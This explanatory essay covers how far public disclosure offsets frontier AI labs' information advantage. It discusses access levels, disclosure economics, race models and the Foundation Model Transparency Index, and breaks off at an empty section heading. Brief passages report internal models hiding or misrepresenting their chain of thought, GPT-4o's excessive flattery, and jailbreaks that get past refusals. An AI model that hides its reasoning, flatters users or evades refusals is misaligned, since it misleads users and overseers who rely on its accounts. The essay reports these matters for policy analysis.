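# Public access to information about frontier AI, and how far it offsets the advantage of large laboratories

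## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of the frontier developers, the small number of companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Each developer knows how it trained its models, on what data, how they did in testing, how customers use them and what has gone wrong. Outsiders learn these things late or never. This informational advantage matters to governments that write rules for AI, scientists who want to check a company's claims, and businesses that buy the models. Developers can narrow the gap through disclosure, the release of information, but how much it narrows depends on what they release and who receives it.

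### What the companies hold

A model like the one behind ChatGPT starts as a design, called its architecture, which sets how many adjustable numbers the model contains and how they combine. In training, engineers run huge amounts of text through the model, and a program adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the text well. The final numbers are called the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, so most frontier developers guard them closely. Outside researchers want the weights and the architecture because a model's behaviour reveals only part of how it works and what it can do. With them, a researcher can examine what the model computes on the way to an answer, or retrain it slightly to find out whether it has a dangerous skill hidden by the released version's refusals.

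Only the developer knows in full what text a model was trained on. This information matters to writers and publishers, and to anyone interpreting a test score, since a model trained on the test questions may simply reproduce the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, accidentally included in GPT-4's training data and left BIG-bench out of the reported results. An outsider without access to the data could at best have suspected the overlap.

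Developers know how much calculation, or compute, a training run uses, while outsiders mostly estimate it. Outsiders want the figure because it is a rough guide to a model's cost and ability and helps with forecasting. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI's engineers predicted the finished model's error in guessing the next word in a body of computer code. They fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to much smaller models trained in the same way, where C is the compute, L is the error, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The forecast was accurate. OpenAI published the curve with its compute axis rescaled so that GPT-4 sat at 1, so readers can check the fit without learning how much compute GPT-4 took.

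Developers also test their models before release and choose how much of the testing to report. They usually report it in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders want the results to prepare defences, and the methods to judge whether the results support the company's conclusions. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two cases from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests, and until then outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. Published results are not always enough to judge a model's risk either. One independent analyst read OpenAI's biological-risk results for its o1-preview model and still could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk".

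Usage data are split between AI developers, which see traffic across their own services, and businesses that build on their models, which hold their own logs, instructions and records of what the software did. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator investigating an accident typically starts with inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more. Economists want usage data to study work, and safety researchers to study misuse.

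Incidents are even harder to count from outside. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the AI Incident Database, a public register, listed 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before. A public register cannot include incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. Outsiders want to know about these incidents because other developers may be about to repeat them.

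Finally, AI companies have internal-only models, which they use but have not released to customers. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, let alone what it can do, even though it is the best evidence of what the public will face next.

Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. For example, OpenAI's own testing missed the excessive flattery in a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model.

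### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access that testers can have to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and reads the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest of the internals, including activations (the intermediate values the model computes) and gradients (which show how a small change in the weights would change the output), and lets the tester fine-tune the model, or train it further.

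The level of access limits what a test can prove. A black-box tester who gets no dangerous help from a model cannot be sure whether the model lacks the ability or the tester asked badly. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to make testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access also carries a risk for the developer, since a tester can use word probabilities to work out secret details of a model's size and architecture.

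Evaluators need documents and time as well. Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. And even a full copy of the weights would not supply what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" material, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. (Usage varies. *AI Forensics* applies "grey-box" to the logs and instructions that a business customer holds, a quite different thing from word probabilities.)

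Many recent models write out working text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Companies often hide it from customers or show only a summary, though some evaluators receive it along with black-box access. It can help evaluators tell whether a model is holding back or has reached its limit, but it may be becoming less useful for this. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Madison Mills of the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some of them told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version of it.

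Some developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Qwen and DeepSeek models from China, whose weights anyone can download. Any researcher with suitable hardware then has white-box access, but the developer may still keep the training data and code secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can study how it was made as well as what it does.

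### Who gets told

A developer can disclose information to the public, to a government or to evaluators it chooses, and these groups often receive very different amounts. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They told the public that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and are not shared by the newer "post-quantum" standards, but withheld their methods.

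Chosen evaluators have more access than the public but less than the companies themselves. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Apollo Research have both had deeper access than the public in pilot projects, as have the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers decide whether to grant this access, and they also have some control over what happens afterwards. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Evaluators may therefore learn a good deal that the public does not.

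### How publication narrowed

The secrecy is fairly recent. In the 2010s, technology companies hired academics away from universities by promising that they could keep publishing, as Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer architecture, which OpenAI then used to build its GPT models. "Everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time," Richard Socher, head of the AI company You.com, told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet.

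ChatGPT's success after November 2022 showed how much money there was in selling models. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that the model was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data and then further trained using human feedback. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to give additional third parties more technical detail than it gave the public, so that they could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

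Other laboratories also began to share less. By early 2024 Google was disclosing little about how its Gemini models worked, and Anthropic was publishing its safety research but withholding findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. In April 2025 current and former staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described tighter publication rules to the *Financial Times*. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and one researcher could not imagine it releasing the transformer papers under the new rules.

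John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his team looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of over $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in one. OpenAI alone accounted for nearly 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026) notes in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that the team did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now put their research. The count is therefore stronger evidence that companies have moved away from journals and conferences than that they have stopped sharing research.

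The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the most capable models as now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Of 95 notable models that appeared in 2025, 80 came without training code. Average scores on a Stanford index of company transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

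Employment contracts also limit what outsiders can learn from employees. In November 2026, DeepMind employees were contesting clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remain in dispute.

### How large the advantage is

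Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, has tried to estimate how useful AI companies' private information is. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), which he drafted and a colleague edited, he compares the private information that an employee of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally gets with a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He asks what value of n would make the two equally valuable to him, counting only information that helps to make AI go well. His median guess in May 2026 was 2.5 months, and the company staff he had asked gave similar answers.

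The figure is an equivalence rather than a measured delay, because some of what an employee sees will be public next month and some never will be. The figure also leaves out other benefits of being inside, such as early use of the newest models for one's own research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay was also posted, added that insiders learn by running experiments, which reading cannot replace.

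Shlegeris based the estimate on three kinds of knowledge. He gave most weight to knowledge of safety work and company conduct: how staff train a model to behave well, what problems they find, how they fix them, and which colleagues would make good decisions under pressure. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks outsiders know very little about it, but another LessWrong reader thought this was overstated, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have written about the subject. Some insiders told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risk that models will pursue aims their makers did not intend, while others said it had changed their view only a little.

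Knowledge of what new models can do came second. OpenAI finished the main phase of GPT-4's training about seven months before release. It also kept o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, secret for ten months. That count runs from November 2023, when o1's forerunner "Q*" already existed, to September 2024. Shlegeris thought that such delays had since become rare because competition forced companies to release quickly. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release but still published test results a month after it began using the model internally.

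He ranked algorithms and architecture last. He argued that open-weight models trail closed ones only modestly and reveal many of the methods. There have been exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Anthropic and OpenAI staff knew these laws before DeepMind published them. A LessWrong reader argued that open-weight models lag much further outside coding and similar tasks, but agreed that the companies have few technical secrets and credited most of their lead to compute.

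All this is Shlegeris's guess, and he has unusually good access to information. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time, hears the rumours and occasionally receives what look like leaks. An academic without those friends, a journalist or an official in a small country knows much less, so the equivalent n must be larger for them. The estimate also concerns safety, and a rival engineer who wanted to copy a model would value the training data and methods far more highly than Shlegeris does.

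Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink for a while and then widen, perhaps sharply, once AI speeds up AI research. A company whose models help it pull ahead has less need to release them and can keep the best for its own laboratory. Less information may also spread through gossip, and products that package a model inside a finished application reveal less about the model. Each month of delay would matter more because more would happen in it, and the public might not have its say until the important decisions had become irreversible. He thought regulation could help counter this. A California law already requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

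Part of that forecast may have come true within six months. In November 2026 Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future ones in-house permanently. Her sources were anonymous, but the cryptography findings that the companies announced two weeks later also came from unreleased models. Outsiders cannot work out how long the companies knew about those findings before the public did, because both companies withheld the exact dates of discovery.

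## The arguments for and against disclosure

Disputes about disclosure are mostly about which information a company should release, to whom and how soon. Publishing safety test results is a much smaller step than publishing a model's weights, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) works through many of these disputes. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety. The report, written by academics, takes no position on particular laws.

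### The case for disclosure

Companies have a commercial reason to describe their models favourably, and outsiders cannot repeat a test without knowing how the company ran it. Unless the company discloses its methods, people have to take its safety claims on trust. Bommasani and colleagues cite the oil industry as an example of how such trust can be misplaced. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

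Disclosure alone might not have solved the problem. Tobacco companies misled the public even when evidence was available, so the California report also recommends independent checks. AI also differs from oil because developers do not fully understand their own products, and they cannot disclose risks they have not found.

Disclosure also affects which questions researchers can ask. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a few closed companies hold the most capable models and the largest computing clusters, and therefore decide which research is permissible. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites a recent policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski criticizes the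 company for assuming the decision was its to make.

Information alone would not make researchers independent, though, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which universities could not afford even if they knew exactly how to do it. Konwinski therefore wants a publicly and philanthropically funded "research commons" with its own computing power and staff, but he accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies.

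Governments need information about AI to buy it, write policy and enforce the law. Business customers need it to compare products. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies would have more reason to compete on safety if their practices were public. Companies could instead inform regulators and large customers in confidence. The California report accepts this for some information but often prefers publication, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm and governments have limited staff. The argument about competition is weaker, because it depends on customers caring enough about safety to switch, and much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on people who never bought it.

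Newcomers could compete more easily if they did not have to rediscover what larger companies already know. Ideas and software cost little to copy, and one firm's use of them does not prevent another's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects openness to give more groups access to AI close to the most advanced. He also points out that once everyone has the same algorithms, success depends more on computing power and data, which favours those already rich. Open weights partly solve this problem, since a newcomer can build on a finished model without paying to train one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* credits open weights with spreading the technology faster.

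Finally, openness can reveal dangers sooner. Models from different developers often share weaknesses. A "jailbreak", or prompt that gets past one model's refusals, may work on many others, so a warning about one model can help several companies. Bommasani and colleagues say that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for such problems and are more varied than any company's own team. Bostrom adds that developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about the abilities. Outsiders might correct that bias. Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, however. To address this, the California report adopts the standard practice in computer security of telling the people who can fix the flaw first, and the public later.

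### The case against disclosure

A company may spend years finding a training method that works. A competitor or hostile government that reads about it can skip the failed attempts. OpenAI gave competition as one of its two reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive material to a government that keeps information secure. Their reply works well for safety practices and most test results, but less well for training methods, because a company rarely knows exactly what its competitors have worked out. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

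The argument from misuse applies most strongly to weights. Anyone who has them can train away a model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that proprietary systems controlling what everyone reads would be a much greater danger than "any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open-source AI. He made that comparison before AI models could find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, and it is harder to defend now. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in tiers, with more openness for those that have passed a rigorous risk assessment. None of this is a reason to hide general information about risks, especially risks that other models have already shown.

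Training data and usage records can contain personal information, so publishing them could invade people's privacy. Bommasani and colleagues answer that most of the disclosures they want concern a company's own conduct and contain no personal information. They acknowledge that disclosure and privacy may conflict over internal training data and detailed usage data, for which summary figures are only a partial substitute.

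Companies may also invest less in research if they cannot keep the results to themselves. Bostrom traces this concern to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that temporary monopoly profits make products more expensive now but fund later inventions. Bostrom then lists reasons companies would still innovate under openness. Copying takes time, so an inventor still gets a head start. Doing research keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries. Talented researchers also prefer employers who let them publish, although this did not stop companies from publishing less after ChatGPT's release. Openness would also save money, because laboratories would duplicate less of each other's work. Bostrom is unsure whether a general rule in favour of openness would speed up AI research or slow it down, but he thinks one laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed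 it up.

Some critics object that disclosure achieves too little. Publishing a document does not compensate anyone for harm or prevent the next accident, and a company may use it to look responsible without changing its behaviour, which scholars call "transparency washing". The California report's answer is to make information public, so that journalists, researchers and governments can all act on it, and to plan in advance how someone will use it. This answer supports designing disclosure carefully, but it also concedes the critics' main point that a published safety test will not hold a company to account unless somebody has the power to respond to it.

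US companies can also object on constitutional grounds, because a duty to publish may count as compelled speech. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a duty that covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not too burdensome.

More broadly, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry could be more open while giving up little or none of these other values. They "strongly believe" that AI companies have not reached what economists call the "Pareto frontier", where nobody can have more of one good thing without giving up some of another, because both the technology and the industry's habits are immature. Companies have already gathered much of the information for their own use, so reporting it would take little extra work. But disclosure may hurt them more by helping competitors, and having already gathered the information does not reduce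 that harm. Economic theory suggests that companies would need less prompting to disclose if they really had almost nothing to lose by it.

### Why companies stay silent

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, firms will disclose everything even if no law requires it. Smith gives the proof, which economists call unravelling, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

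Suppose that firms' quality varies evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it to buyers for free or say nothing. If every firm said nothing, buyers would value each at the average, 50, so firms above 50 would disclose. Buyers would then realise that the silent firms lay between 0 and 50 and would value them at 25, so firms above 25 would disclose as well. This continues until every firm above 0 discloses. It cannot stop earlier, because the best firms in any silent group are worth more than the group's average and so gain by disclosing.

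Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process does stop early if disclosure has a cost. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, notes that his result matches Grossman's when the cost is zero. Let c be the cost and T the quality at which a firm does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. If it discloses, it gets T − c. If it stays silent, buyers value it at T/2, the average of all firms between 0 and T. Setting the two equal gives:

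T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, firms with a quality below 20 stay silent and buyers value them at 10. If it costs 30, firms below 60 stay silent and buyers value them at 30. A firm with a quality of 55 is then worth 25 more than buyers think, but proving it would cost 30. Once the cost reaches 50, even the best firm gains nothing by disclosing.

Under this model, AI companies' silence suggests that disclosure harms them more than Bommasani and colleagues think, or that the conditions for unravelling do not hold. Several of those conditions clearly do not hold.

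Buyers can be sure that silence means bad news only if they know the firm has something to disclose. A 1985 paper by Ronald Dye analyzes what happens when they don't know this. Suppose disclosure is free, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of all firms do not know their own quality. Buyers cannot tell an ignorant firm from one that is hiding bad news, so they value any silent firm at about 41, and firms that know their quality is lower stay silent. AI companies can benefit from the same uncertainty. Google's early silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, could have meant that its safety results were bad or that it had none.

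Unravelling also depends on firms being able to prove what they disclose. An AI company can often publish only a claim that outsiders cannot check, and it can choose the test that makes its model look best. In the theory, quality is also a single number, whereas a real model may be excellent at programming but unsafe. Customers who can try the programming themselves may not ask about safety.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, an assumption that Smith notes economists often criticise. For an AI company, the most valuable discoveries are probably the most expensive to reveal, so the best firms may stay silent about their methods, the opposite of the pattern in the example. A firm also has good reason to publish news that discourages its rivals, but not news that would show them a new method or market worth pursuing. This may be why companies readily publish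 impressive test scores and say little about how they achieved them.

### Whether openness sharpens a race

If developers are racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, information about their rivals may affect how much care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple model. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

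A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety, for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

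| What the teams know | Strong enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Weaker enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both cases the teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is most dangerous when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. Close races are common enough to make public knowledge the most dangerous condition in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

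The teams in this model learn only how strong their rivals are. The model does not cover the case where a company publishes its methods and so makes its rivals stronger. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their model of two competing states, the chance that state i beats state j is

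exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

where k is capability minus safety and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. If m is 6, the same lead gives 65%, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one.

Public information may lead states to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut back on safety if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In the example they plotted, the switch comes at m = 6. A state that knows nothing about either side's capability is still never more dangerous than one that knows its own.

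Information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War illustrates both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US built up its own quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. The public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, prompting President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had given low priority. These cases show that the effects are plausible, but they were not chosen in a way that could test the model.

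Whether publishing information about AI is dangerous depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. At present several companies sell comparable models, and a company that falls a few months behind can recover. A small lead therefore seems to be worth little, and in such a race public test results should do more good than harm. That balance could reverse if AI begins to speed up AI research enough for a small lead to grow rapidly.

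Bostrom worries that openness about methods would make the race closer by letting more groups reach the front. He imagines a leading developer that needs six more months to make a finished AI safe. If a less careful rival is only weeks behind, the developer cannot pause without giving up its lead. A close race also makes it harder to accept a safety measure that slows the AI down, but it makes one small group less likely to take all the benefits of advanced AI.

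His conclusions depend on the kind of information. He thinks openness about safety techniques is plainly good, provided it does not reveal too much else, and openness about a company's goals and governance is generally welcome. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but might intensify the race. Openness about scientific methods and code could be dangerous near the end of the race but is less so early on, when the information would spread anyway. A company could start open and become secretive later, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits. Several large laboratories have since stopped being open, well before the point he had in mind.

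In other models, sharing can reduce the danger between some rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when two states are only moderately hostile, the lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Helping it catch up could then be a mistake, but between bitter enemies, such help can lower the risk. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. Under some conditions, neither side has a reason to break the bargain.

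### A plan for near-total research transparency

The AI 2040 plan, part of a scenario about the future of AI, goes much further. It assumes that the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development and can verify compliance without having to trust each other. Under "total research transparency", frontier developers would publish nearly all their algorithms, code, documentation and experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret.

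AI research would take place in special data centres. Members of the public could buy computing time there and run experiments with the same access as a company's own researchers. They could also request information from the centres' records, and anything released to one person would go into a database open to everyone. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing information would help stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, but it would be only one layer of protection, since a terabyte could leave at that speed in under twelve days.

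The plan answers the racing argument by reducing what a company gains from rushing. Bostrom feared that shared methods would leave a careful developer unable to pause. Under the plan, the international agreement sets the pace, and a company that discovers a better algorithm has to share it almost at once. Companies also now have a reason to develop models whose reasoning humans cannot read, in case a rival does so first. If all research were visible, each company could see whether any other was trying. Regulators would also no longer depend on company employees, who have a conflict of interest, to explain the latest technology.

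The drawback of publishing algorithms is that secret projects elsewhere could use them. The plan includes a "filtered" alternative, in which researchers work inside a secure boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The only things that could leave are partly redacted reports, weights on their way to data centres that serve customers, and the researchers themselves. The plan's very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency and 47% under the filtered version. The gap is modest because researchers can remember an algorithm and describe it after they leave. A stricter version, which would also keep researchers and auditors inside with no outside communication, would cut the figure to 14%.

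The plan calls for total transparency on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. If information were filtered, a small group of insiders would have to find every mistake in a company's safety arguments. But a company that cannot hide embarrassing results may avoid running the tests that would produce them. Leading companies and parts of the US government would probably also oppose total transparency. The proposal also offers little guidance to a single company today, which could publish its methods but could not make its rivals slow down or do the same.

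## Voluntary disclosure and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Few laws oblige AI companies to publish details of their models, so the public depends largely on what the companies choose to release. The main attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the index's average score fell in 2025, but the scores support a narrower conclusion than the title.

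### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns one point for each one that its disclosures satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest set. The first 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and the work of people who write or label data. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 cover its use, including who uses it, what the company forbids and how it deals with misuse.

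One indicator covers web crawling, the automatic copying of web pages for training data. To earn the point, a company must name its crawler and explain how website owners can opt out, including whether the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names its crawler, IBMCrawlerBot, and the scorers note that it follows robots.txt. A publisher can use this information to block the crawler, but not to find out which sites IBM has already copied. Another indicator covers which of a company's products supply user data for training. IBM earned that point by stating that it does not train its Granite models on customers' prompts.

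In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. From 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include information the companies had never published. They contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, but only seven agreed to write a report. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

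The researchers then wrote reports on six important companies that had not submitted one, using only official company sources. They also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found for eight. People still had to discard the irrelevant information it returned.

Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Every company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. Companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average.

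### Scores and gaps

The three editions differ in ways that matter for any comparison between them:

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Indicators | Who wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | Companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Companies (7), researchers (6) |

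No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that companies were selling in the spring of 2025:

| Company | Model | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Report by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
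| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | New | Researchers |

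Companies were most secretive about training data. The average company earned 15% of the points on the five indicators for the data's size, languages, subject matter, availability to outsiders and replicability. The averages were also low for usage data (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact (29%). Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost to build.

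Companies disclosed more where lawyers or customers already expect a document. All 13 companies published terms of use, a log of changes and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Twelve published tests of their model's abilities, which help to sell it, but only four evaluated its risks before release and published the results with the model.

Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that competitors could combine an exact compute figure with details of a model's architecture and data to work out its approach. It also feared that attackers could use details of its training data to plant harmful material in it.

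### Whether transparency fell

Much of the 17-point drop came from a change in which companies took part. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about six points, from roughly 55 to 49. The five companies that left the index had averaged more than 60, while the four that joined averaged 21.5.

Even the six-point drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers also made the scoring stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation". It must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that claims outsiders can repeat its tests must now publish the code and prompts. A few indicators became easier to meet, since companies need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data rather than all of them.

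Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Companies can reveal unpublished facts, such as an organisation chart, that no outsider could find. But the companies that took part may also have been more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues found that they averaged 4.6 out of six points on indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights, compared with 3.5 for the others. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so part of the decline in their scores may come from the change of author.

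The 2024 increase has a similar problem. The indicators had not changed, but companies could now answer them directly, and they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public did learn more that year, though some of the new information was minor, such as a statement that a company had not hired people to create training data.

Better evidence of a retreat comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had once published. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using 6 × 10²³ calculations, and estimated the energy used and carbon emitted. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. In its document on GPT-4, OpenAI had explained how staff and software detect misuse and when they warn, suspend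 or ban a user, but it gave much less detail in its document on o3. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

A company can lose a point without the public knowing less. Meta lost one because it stopped giving the number of chips used for training. It did report 7.38 million chip-hours on a named type of chip, which is more useful for estimating compute than its earlier answer of 16,000 chips with no duration. Mistral lost its point for open weights because the researchers scored the downloadable Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025.

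Wan and colleagues give examples of these reversals but no total. OpenAI and Meta became more secretive about some things, while IBM and Writer became more open. The index cannot show how far the whole industry moved.

### Why open-weight developers score low

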